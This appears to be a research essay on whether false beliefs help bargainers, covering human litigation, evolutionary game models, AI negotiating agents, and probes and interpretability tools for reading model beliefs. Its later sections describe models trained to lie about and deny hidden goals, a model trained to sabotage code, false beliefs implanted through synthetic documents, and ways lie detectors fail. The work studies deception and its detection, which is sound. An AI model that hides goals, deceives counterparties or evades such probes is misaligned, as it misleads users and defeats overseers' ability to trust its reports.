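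Yasutora Watanabe found an average delay of 1.7 years before settlement in a large set of medical malpractice cases. Such long delays fit Yildiz's account of people who wait for evidence to prove them right, but they also fit the older theory that litigants hold out to show that they have a strong case.

Evidence from arbitration counts against a simple version of the optimism theory. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any award. In final-offer arbitration, which some employers and unions use for pay disputes, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer. There are more settlements under the final-offer system, though one might expect fewer if winner-take-all rules always magnified optimism. Henry Farber and Max Bazerman concluded in 1989 that optimism alone can't explain this. Unlike in an all-or-nothing trial, the two sides set the two possible awards, and a moderate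 offer limits what either can lose.

Experiments on war rely on games, such as the one in *Overconfidence in wargames* (Dominic Johnson and colleagues, 2006), in which players led imaginary countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, they predicted that they would do better than average, and those who were more overconfident were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident and more aggressive than women. Because the researchers did not assign confidence at random, another trait, such as a taste for risk or competition, could have produced both the confidence and the attacks. The players also decided alone, whereas real leaders have generals and diplomats who may question an optimistic forecast or encourage it.

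### Why overconfident litigants may persist

In *The Evolution and Persistence of Optimism in Litigation* (2006), the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill used an evolutionary model to explain why optimism persists among lawyers, even though those whose optimism leads to expensive trials should lose business to more realistic competitors. He argued that a moderately optimistic litigant can threaten more believably to go to trial, and so gets better settlements. Too much optimism leads to trials that cost more than the better settlements are worth.

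In the dispute over 100, suppose each side can see the other's estimate, and they split equally whatever is left after each gets the minimum it would accept. If A overestimates its chance of winning by a and B by b, they reach a deal if a + b is at most 0.2, and A gets 50 + 50(a − b). Otherwise they fight, and each gets 40 on average. The table shows A's true payoff.

| | B is accurate | B overestimates by 0.1 | B overestimates by 0.2 |
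|---|---|---|---|
| **A is accurate** | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| **A overestimates by 0.1** | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| **A overestimates by 0.2** | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Among accurate people, someone who overestimates by 0.2 does best and gets 60. As such people become more common, they meet and fight each other more often. If everyone instead overestimates by 0.1, each gets 50, the same as if everyone were accurate. Nobody can then gain by changing, because a more optimistic person would end up fighting and get 40, and an accurate person would get 45.

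Optimism can therefore persist even though it benefits nobody, and it leaves these people close to conflict. If the cost of fighting fell from 10 to 9 each, their estimates would be too far apart for a deal, and every pair would fight. A mistake about the other side's confidence could also cause a fight. If B thought A was a realist and would offer no more than 50, an A who insisted on 60 would fight and get 40.

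## How AI systems could come to hold strategically false beliefs

Moderate optimism may have spread among litigants over many years of competition, but an AI system could acquire a useful false belief much faster. Training against other agents might favour the belief, a user might plant it to get a better deal, or the system might rewrite itself or build a successor that holds it. In each case, however, the developer, user or system could often get firm bargaining directly, without creating a false belief.

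### Training against other agents

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. If agents learn by bargaining with one another for profit, their training resembles the indirect evolutionary approach, in which dispositions spread according to the true payoffs they bring. As in the two-firm market, a false belief then raises an agent's profit only if opponents respond to that belief.

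In practice, the opponent often stays fixed. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to haggle with a stronger model that did not learn. A fixed opponent may give way to a tough offer during a conversation, but it cannot learn over many deals that an agent never yields. Reinforcement learning made the agents less stubborn, and they closed more deals but kept less of the gains than after an earlier stage of training on examples.

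Even with opponents that adapt, a serious objection is that training can alter anything a model does. If holding out is advantageous, training can make the model hold out regardless of what it believes. Selection would favour the false belief only if training could not produce the stubborn behaviour directly, or could do so less easily than it could instil the belief.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) examines a version of this objection. Earlier models assumed that every agent plays an equilibrium based on its own preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents that everyone can recognise and that take a fixed action whatever their opponent is like. Their other agents have unusual preferences, not false beliefs. These agents give some weight to the opponent's payoff, and the weight is positive for altruists and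 negative for spiteful agents.

The two-firm market is one case of their main example. If firms differ only in how much they care about each other's profit, the stable firm is spiteful and counts each unit of its rival's profit as a loss of a third of a unit. The table shows how well a newcomer with a fixed output can do against spiteful firms and other types. The third row applies the same calculation to the firms that overestimate the intercept by 2.4.

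| Established firms | Profit among themselves | Newcomer's best fixed output | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and respond to rivals | 16 | 6 | 18 |
| Spiteful, and respond to rivals | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistaken, and respond to rivals | 11.52 | 4.8 | 11.52 |
| Always produce 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A newcomer that always takes the same action can exploit firms with accurate beliefs, but not spiteful or mistaken ones. It does exactly as well as the spiteful or mistaken firms, though, so the payoffs don't favour distorted preferences or beliefs over a fixed action. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a class of symmetric games where fixed actions are possible, unusual preferences can remain stable, but so can a population that always plays the ordinary equilibrium.

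Next, suppose that calculating a best response costs something, however little. Firms that always produce 4.8 then displace the mistaken firms, because they earn the same without that cost. But a firm that always produces 3.6 earns 12.96 against them, while they earn only 11.52 against each other. In the model with preferences, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the only stable outcome is the fixed ordinary equilibrium, which here means that every firm produces 4, so both the distortion and the aggressive behaviour it supported disappear.

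The result changes when agents play several different games. An agent that relies on fixed actions may need a separate one for each game, while a single preference can work in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two games, and penalized each strategy for every separate number it used. When the penalty was high enough, populations usually settled on a preference, which was spiteful or altruistic if agents had strong effects on each other's payoffs in at least one game. The penalty was 0.001 or 0.002 in most of the simulations, compared with a payoff of about 0.25 in a game where the players barely affected each other. But it was at least 100 times the penalty for calculating a best response, and DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this ratio may look unrealistic.

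They suggest that the argument may apply to AI, because developers often penalise complex policies and neural networks may have a built-in bias towards simple ones. Agents trained together on varied tasks might therefore develop spite or altruism. The argument gives less reason to expect false beliefs. A dislike of the other side's gains can guide an agent in almost any bargain, whereas an inflated estimate of demand applies to one market. To save as much complexity as a preference does, a false belief would have to be very general, such as a conviction that other agents usually give way. But a more general false belief also distorts more of the agent's other decisions.

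In experiments with language models, training produced the stubborn behaviour directly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) rewarded a small Qwen3 model for its profit as a buyer, as a seller, or as both. The model's instructions included its reservation price, the worst price it should accept. Training as a buyer lowered prices by about 0.45 of the gap between the two sides' reservation prices, and training as a seller raised them by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the algorithm. In one case, the average price was higher than the item was worth to the buyer. Another model rated the trained agents as less honest about their reservation prices than before. The study did not examine the agents' internals, so it cannot rule out a change in belief, but tougher offers and more misleading claims are enough to explain the profits.

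They conclude that developers will need honesty constraints or similar measures before deploying such negotiators. These measures could partly prevent deliberate lying. But if training punishes a model for saying what it believes to be false, a model that sincerely overrates its position can still make inflated claims without penalty. This is the same argument as in Trivers's theory of self-deception, and it may be the strongest one for expecting training to produce false beliefs.

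### What a user tells its negotiator

People have good reasons to keep secrets from an agent that negotiates for them. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models as agents in simulated consumer disputes and sales. Depending on the model, the agent revealed the user's reservation price in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The simulated counterparty then offered exactly that price and refused to change its offer. When Liu added one revealing sentence to the messages of a competent scripted agent, the agent's share of the available gains fell from 0.70 to zero.

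*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that asked for a quote for a house move and volunteered its client's $4,200 budget to the dispatcher. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that an opponent may be able to infer a budget from the pattern of an agent's offers, even if the agent never states it.

An agent that doesn't know its user's limit can't reveal it, but it also can't tell when to walk away. The user could tell it to ask before accepting any offer, or could give it a false limit. Suppose a buyer would pay $1,000 but tells the agent that $800 is the most they can afford. The agent will sincerely refuse $850, and the seller can't get a higher figure out of it by questioning it. But the buyer loses the purchase if the seller needs $900. An honest instruction to spend no more than $800 would produce the same refusal, though the agent might then reveal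 that the buyer has more money.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes close to testing a planted error of this kind. Nine models bargained over supply contracts that lost value with each round of delay. Liang and Xu varied how costly the agent thought delay was for its own side, then calculated what the result would be worth to a user whose true cost was different. The opponent saw the same figure as the agent.

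| True cost of each round's delay | Best figure to give a seller's agent | Best figure to give a buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The truth, for all nine models | The truth for four models, a higher cost for five |
| 30% | 10% for seven models, the truth for two | The truth for four models, 10% for three, 60% for two |

Standard bargaining theory predicts that the more patient side gets more, which fits the sellers who gained from seeming more patient but not the buyers who gained from seeming less patient. Liang and Xu probably overestimate these gains, because they chose the best figure using the same negotiations in which they measured its effect. The false figure also misled the opponent, whereas the rival in the two-firm market was not misled. Because the figure is part of the formula the agent has to maximise, changing it arguably changes the agent's goal more than its beliefs.

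Withholding information about the opponent can have large effects. In another part of their study, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had copies of the same model haggle over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides named a price simultaneously. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. An uninformed agent knew only the range of its opponent's reservation price, while the informed agent knew both reservation prices. The table shows average shares of the available gains over 80 negotiations per condition.

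| Model | Buyer, both informed | Buyer, only seller informed | Seller, both informed | Seller, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

Uninformed agents did better in every case. About two-thirds of the time, they opened with a price beyond what the other side could accept, compared with 5–7% of the time when both sides were informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this advantage to Schelling's idea that weakness can be a strength. But informed agents also opened more softly and conceded more against uninformed opponents than against informed ones, and a tougher opponent might concede less. The small Qwen3 model used for training did not show the effect.

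*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale. AI sellers that learned the buyer's priorities did worse than those that didn't. Their written reasoning identified the priorities correctly and early, but they used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer without getting enough in return. A user can't be confident that a carefully chosen false belief will make a model bargain firmly if accurate beliefs don't reliably make it bargain well.

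Ignorance doesn't always help, either. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Giving exact information only to the sellers raised the sellers' share in all four models tested, and giving it only to the buyers lowered that share. In two-person haggling with a single offer and a single reply, the effect depended on who made the offer. Compared with negotiations where both sides knew only whether a profitable price existed, giving exact information only to the seller increased the seller's gains in all ten models when the seller made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, it left the seller's gains unchanged or lower in nine of the ten.

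All three experiments varied how much an agent knew about its opponent, but none gave it false information, such as telling a buyer that the seller was desperate. Doing so would test more directly whether falsely optimistic beliefs help an agent.

A user can also ask an agent to bargain hard. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Items sold for about $6 more when sellers had told their agents to be aggressive, but almost all of this was because those sellers had asked for higher prices to begin with. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what sellers received. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay significantly less either. The choice of model mattered more. In parallel versions of the market, the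 stronger model sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than the weaker one, when the median price was $12. The employees chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence about hard bargaining than a randomised comparison would be.

An agent that never conceded did badly in Liu's simulations, with the counterparty walking away in 97% of scenarios. Liu had programmed the counterparty to leave after repeated unacceptable proposals, so the figure partly reflects that choice. But Bergemann and colleagues also found that the best strategy included concessions. In their tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, the most successful model opened with extreme demands, then conceded enough to close the deal. It got both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. An agent that was sure its opponent would give way would see no reason to make those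 concessions.

### A system that chooses its own beliefs

An AI system that could edit itself or train a successor might choose beliefs for their effect on opponents. Suppose such a system expects to play Chicken and builds a successor that is certain other drivers always swerve, and therefore drives straight. A successor that understood the game but always drove straight anyway would do at least as well against drivers who could predict it. It could also be built to make exceptions, such as swerving if the other car's steering wheel is locked.

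The builder would therefore need a reason to prefer the false belief. The builder might not foresee all the games its successor will play, and an optimistic outlook could guide the successor where no instruction applies. Or other agents might find it easier to check what the successor believes than what it will do.

The belief would also have to last, but a successor that learns from experience will notice that some drivers don't swerve. To prevent this, the builder would have to give it a model of the world that excludes the truth, like those of the firms in He and Libgober's paper, or stop it from learning, which would make it worse at other tasks.

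If the builder stays in control, it can withdraw a successor whose belief has become dangerous. But opponents can then negotiate with the builder, much as Schelling's seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. A system that rewrites its own beliefs avoids this problem, but afterwards nobody may know that the belief is false.

### What else the belief would affect

Developers use the same model for many tasks, so a false belief acquired in training could affect all of them. A purchasing agent that overrates its bargaining power might also plan a budget around discounts it won't get, or turn away a backup supplier. A user can avoid most of this damage by planting the false belief in the instructions for a single negotiation. Beliefs planted this way are therefore the least damaging kind for the user, provided that the agent doesn't also handle the user's planning.

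Copies of a model may also negotiate with each other. If training has convinced the model that other agents give way, both sides will hold that belief, and their mutual optimism may lead to deadlock. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a similar loss from toughness alone. After they trained one model to play both buyer and seller, its copies reached fewer deals with each other than before, and in some conditions their total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

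Opponents who know about a false belief can exploit it. For example, a landlord who knew that a firm overestimated demand could charge it more rent than the business earned. Opponents can also create false beliefs. Erdogan and colleagues describe a sale in which the item cost the seller $22.40 and was worth $26.60 to the buyer. The seller's agent falsely said that $25 was below its cost. The buyer's agent then reasoned that the cost was probably above $25, and offered $26 as its final price. The seller's agent refused and neither side gained anything, so the false belief didn't help the agent that had encouraged it.

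### Does competition reward agents that keep updating?

Soto compared updateless agents, which stake everything on their prior, to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. Staking everything on every toss gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler has a more than 99% chance of being ruined within ten tosses. Gamblers who follow a more cautious rule, the Kelly criterion, stake 20% of their money each time and tend to last. Soto thought that agents which keep updating might outlast updateless ones for the same reason. They give up some strategic advantages, but they can avoid the worst conflicts.

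He also saw a case for the opposite conclusion, because agents that respond to whatever they learn may be exploited until they have lost most of their resources. Chicken shows both effects. Suppose again that 5% of drivers always dare, while the rest predict their opponent's policy and respond to it. Over 20 encounters, a driver who always dares loses 10 on average, and a driver who predicts and responds loses 20. But the driver who always dares has a 64% chance of at least one crash. If a single crash eliminates a driver, most of the drivers who always dare will be eliminated despite their better average.

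The comparison with gamblers seems to fit companies that can go bankrupt better than it fits training. A model that crashes in a simulated game loses some reward and then plays the next one, so its average result matters more. The same reasoning would apply to a deluded agent whose belief resists correction. Soto did not say which effect would be stronger, either in training or in later competition between AI systems. He thought the answer could conceivably depend on chance details of how each system was trained.

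## What inspecting an AI system's internals would reward

People have to judge each other's beliefs from words, manner and past behaviour, which a faker may be able to copy. An AI agent also has code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). A counterpart who could read these would have better evidence, but what the agent gained would depend on whether the inspection revealed its beliefs, its plans or both.

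### Words, beliefs and plans

In the two-firm market, suppose the rival assumes that firm 1 sees the market accurately and has made no commitment, unless it has good evidence otherwise. Under that assumption, the rival produces 4. The table shows firm 1's true profit. An accurate firm with no commitment earns 16 in every case.

| Firm 1 | Rival has only firm 1's words | Rival can read firm 1's beliefs | Rival can read its beliefs and plans |
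|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretends to overestimate the intercept by 3** | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| **Really overestimates it by 3** | 13.75 | 18 | 18 |
| **Knows the truth but has committed to producing 6** | 12 | 12 | 18 |

When the rival has only the firm's words to go on, it ignores them, because claiming to be confident costs nothing and any firm would like its rival to cut back. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Without a reaction from the rival, the real error and the commitment both lose money.

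If the rival can read beliefs but not plans, only the false belief helps. The committed firm does badly because the rival sees that it knows the true intercept and so expects it to produce 4. For the same reason, an updateless B in Chicken would crash if A could see that B had no false beliefs but couldn't see its policy of always daring. Inspecting beliefs alone would therefore favour delusion over alternatives that otherwise look better.

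Once the rival can read plans as well, the committed firm also earns 18 and avoids the deluded firm's mistake over the rent, so the false belief no longer gives an advantage.

Each of these steps could fail. Words sometimes persuade, as when the AI buyer believed a seller's false claim about its costs. A rival who can read a false belief may also try to correct it. Here the rival earns 9 while firm 1 is deluded and would earn 16 if firm 1 learned the truth, so it has good reason to share accurate market research with firm 1.

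The last step assumes that a counterpart who can read everything can work out what the agent would do. That is reasonable for a short program like Tennenholtz's, but a neural network's weights don't contain a legible list of its plans. A counterpart could run a copy of the network in many situations and still miss the one that matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, notes that some cooperative agreements require agents to verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. It is studying whether verifying a change in an agent's goals might sometimes be enough. If such checks prove too hard, a counterpart might be able to read only the agent's beliefs, even with complete access to the weights.

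### Are beliefs easier to read than plans?

The evidence on what inspecting an AI system's internals would reward is mixed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The share was 26% on a set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations.

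The tool did less well at finding motives. Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the tool identified the motive 12–15% of the time, and an auditor without it less than 3%. The two results measure different things, so they only tentatively suggest that beliefs are easier to read than goals. The earlier result counts how often a suspicion appeared in the tool's descriptions, and nobody knows how often the model really had one. The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes mention details that were not in the text. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have a similar weakness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that their answers don't indicate how certain they are.

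Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which can reveal some of a model's plans. For each word, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to say that word later. Before Claude wrote a line of rhyming verse, the lens showed the rhyme it had chosen, and replacing the pattern for that rhyme with another changed the whole line. In a model trained to sabotage code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "deliberately" even when the model was handling ordinary requests and its output looked unremarkable.

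Inspection may reveal a model's plans as well as its beliefs. But a planned rhyme is something the model is about to produce, whereas a commitment covers situations that may never arise. If a model running a firm expects its rival to produce 3 units, its activations may not show what it would do if the rival produced 5.

### How accurate would an inspection have to be?

A real belief is worth more than a pretence only if the inspection can usually tell them apart. Suppose half the firms that claim to overestimate the intercept are pretending. The rival tests each firm, both sides learn the result, and the test is equally reliable for believers and pretenders.

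| Accuracy of the test | Profit of a firm that holds the belief | Profit of a pretender |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 15.81 | 18.06 |
| 65% | 16.01 | 17.88 |
| 86% | 16.95 | 16.99 |
| 98% | 17.83 | 16.16 |

An agent does better by holding the belief than by pretending only when the test is right more than about 86% of the time. In Heller and Mohlin's terms, a better test raises the effective cost of deception, because fewer deceptions succeed. The threshold would differ in another market or with a different share of pretenders, but it gives a rough standard for judging the instruments.

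The simplest instrument is a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the activations at one stage of processing as a list of numbers, h. They then choose a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. The trained probe can estimate whether the model represents a new statement as true. Researchers can also train a probe on honest answers and lies to detect when a model's output conflicts with what it represents as true. An agent that feigns a belief produces this conflict, because it asserts something it takes to be false.

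Probes can detect simple lies well. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

Models that have learned to conceal something are a harder test for probes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it. One kind believed that the user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it said it had no idea of the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues checked that the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning and, for some of the models, that it affected answers to new kinds of question. They measured balanced accuracy,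 the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. One established type of probe scored 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. A new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on the first group and 0.65 on the second.

Neither probe would make a real belief worth more than a pretended one in the two-firm example. A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its accuracy because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

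Probes may fail because they detect something that usually goes with truth rather than truth itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models simple questions such as 7 + 6 and told them to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". Seven of eight earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful, apparently because those answers followed instructions. The eighth did well on this test but failed others.

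von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe partly on examples in which the model could obey its instructions only by saying something false. They tested it on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Their measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The new probe scored about 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and at least 0.90 on the two other models tested.

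Better training data and more elaborate probes have also improved results on hidden beliefs. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 conversations and tested them on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. The probes' AUROC was 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, which passes the 86% standard.

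Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908, so a counterpart might learn a good deal from an agent's output probabilities without seeing its activations.

But a model may not hold the same belief in every setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with non-paying users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to non-paying users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for non-paying users may, in some sense, believe that it has no such goal. An inspector could likewise verify a belief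 in one setting that the agent doesn't act on when it bargains.

It can even be unclear whether a model is pretending. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity even after being invited to stop role-playing, though it readily dropped less plausible roles. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. Similarly, whether a buyer's agent believes a false spending limit from its user or is playing along could depend on how plausible the limit seems.

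### False beliefs made to order

Researchers can now deliberately give a model a false belief and measure how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a detailed description of a world where a false claim was true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. Another model used the description to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in a persuasive prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

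They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** For example, they asked for the code for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They warned the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They used probes to test whether the model represented the claim as it represents true statements.

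Direct editing worked poorly. Prompts made models use the claim in other tasks, but the models often abandoned it under pressure. Training on documents produced beliefs that usually survived argument and longer reasoning, though this depended on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event after the model's training data ends** | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Detected none |
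| **Earlier event** | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| **Technical error** | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Detected most |
| **Obvious falsehood** | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected most |

The last column comes from a smaller model and a probe trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. An ordinary truth probe was much less strict, classifying as true most of the implanted claims and most of the claims that a model had only been given in a prompt. A counterpart who relied on it might concede because the AI held a belief that a few minutes of argument would have removed.

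The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text stating it. This seriously undermines the idea that reading a belief reveals what an agent will do. When discussing traffic, a driver could be sure that others swerve, and still hesitate at the wheel.

The original method needs a new round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing each fact before its document. They then asked simple questions about other invented facts and counted how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The rate was 9% before training,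 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000. When the model dealt with invented facts, the Jacobian lens found no more words like "false" or "wrong" in its activations than when it dealt with true ones.

When users pushed back, the model dropped these beliefs more often than those from the original method. The main results also come from a small model, and Sutradhar and Roger think more capable models may be harder to convince. They don't claim to have produced beliefs about the model's own situation, because the model may have only been going along with the prompt.

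A developer could presumably use documents to teach an agent that most opponents give way in the end. The agent might believe this, since it is closer to a plausible news item than to a false law of gravity. However, neither study tested an implanted belief in a negotiation, where every stubborn opponent would be evidence against it. The evidence that implanting works is also weakest for beliefs about the agent's own situation, such as "my user has a better offer elsewhere".

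If such a belief did take hold, a counterpart with access could check whether the agent held it by questioning the agent, arguing with it and applying probes. Finding out whether somebody had planted the belief would be harder. This matters if the counterpart would accommodate an honest mistake but refuse to reward a belief planted to win concessions. The developer's training records might be better evidence of planting than the agent's activations.

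### Who would agree to an inspection?

The company that runs a model controls access to its activations, and the developer of a closed model controls its weights. Anyone can study the weights of an open model, but these don't include the user's instructions or any private training the agent has had after their release.

A user whose agent really is overconfident would like the other side to know it. But activations depend on everything in the agent's instructions, so an inspection that reveals its confidence could also reveal the user's reservation price, and that leak was costly in Liu's simulations. A rival developer that had the weights could also copy the model or practice the negotiation against it. The two sides could ask an auditor to inspect the agent and report only whether it holds a particular belief. Even that report could cost a deluded firm money if it reached the firm's landlord.

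The other side may not want to inspect, for the same reason that players in Copenhagen chose not to see their opponent's demand. If the rival in the two-firm market visibly refuses to inspect firm 1, firm 1's owner has no reason to plant a false belief, and both firms earn 16. Even if the belief is already in place, the rival earns 10 by openly refusing to look and 9 by looking. Refusing is much more dangerous in Chicken, because a driver who dares without checking whether the other is deluded may crash.

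## What trained systems show: bluffing or believing

Many trained systems mislead their opponents, and some beat the best human players partly by doing so. A player can mislead others while judging its own position accurately, so this doesn't show that training favours false beliefs. A system is bluffing if its own estimate is accurate at the moment it misleads. If the estimate is wrong, training may have preserved the error because it changed how opponents behaved, as in the two-firm market, or the error may be an ordinary mistake that helps nobody.

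### How a poker program bluffs

The last round of betting in Texas hold 'em, called the river, gives a simple example. The pot holds 100. Alice's hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and only she knows which. Bob's hand beats only the worthless one. Alice can bet 100, or she can check, betting nothing and letting the better hand take the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her 100.

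If Bob calls, he risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus Alice's bet. If a fraction f of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him 200f − 100(1 − f) on average, which is zero when f is one-third. Alice should therefore bluff once for every two bets with an unbeatable hand. Since her two hands are equally common, she bets with every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones.

| Worthless hands on which Alice bets | Bob's best response | Alice's average winnings |
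|---|---|---|
| None | Always fold | 50 |
| Half | Folding and calling are equally good | 75 |
| All | Always call | 50 |

Bob should call half the time, because a bluff then loses 100 as often as it wins 100 and Alice can't gain by bluffing more.

Alice's beliefs are accurate when she bluffs, since she has to know which hands are worthless to bet on only half of them. If she instead mistook half of her worthless hands for winners, she would bet just as often and still average 75, so no one could tell from her betting record whether she was bluffing or mistaken. The two would differ if Bob could raise, because a bluffer would fold, while a mistaken player would put in more money and lose it.

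A false belief couldn't raise Alice's average above 75 against a good opponent either. When two players' interests are completely opposed, an opponent who responds well can keep a player from averaging more than the equilibrium payoff, whatever that player believes.

Poker programs strike this kind of balance over far more hands. Pluribus, which beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, learned by playing against copies of itself. According to *Let's Read*, a commentary on the research, Pluribus tracked how likely it was to have reached the current situation with each hand it could hold. It worked out what it would do with each of those hands, balanced its play across them, and then took the action for the hand it had. Carnegie Mellon University points out that if a program bet only with its best hands, opponents would soon learn that its bets meant strong hands. *Superhuman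 AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, reports that Pluribus played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents' habits, so its bluffs did not depend on a belief that a particular opponent was timid.

ReBeL, a later program, analyses positions that include a probability for each possible arrangement of the hidden cards, based on what everyone has seen and on all the players' strategies. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) calls such a position a public belief state. These probabilities are common knowledge, so the design does not allow for a player who privately holds a false belief.

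### Stratego and Diplomacy

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and has to deduce where the opponent's are. DeepNash, a program from 2022, ranked third among expert players on Gravon, an online Stratego site. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it bluffing and taking gambles, but adds that "bluffing" and "deception" are words a human observer might naturally use. DeepNash was trained only to learn a Nash equilibrium strategy.

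DeepNash is a less clear case than the poker programs. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that DeepNash's network has four outputs, which predict the value of a position, arrange the pieces, select a piece and move it. None of them estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. If DeepNash forms such estimates, they exist only in its activations, and its wins can't show whether they are accurate. The same is true of a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it purely on wins and losses against itself, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*).

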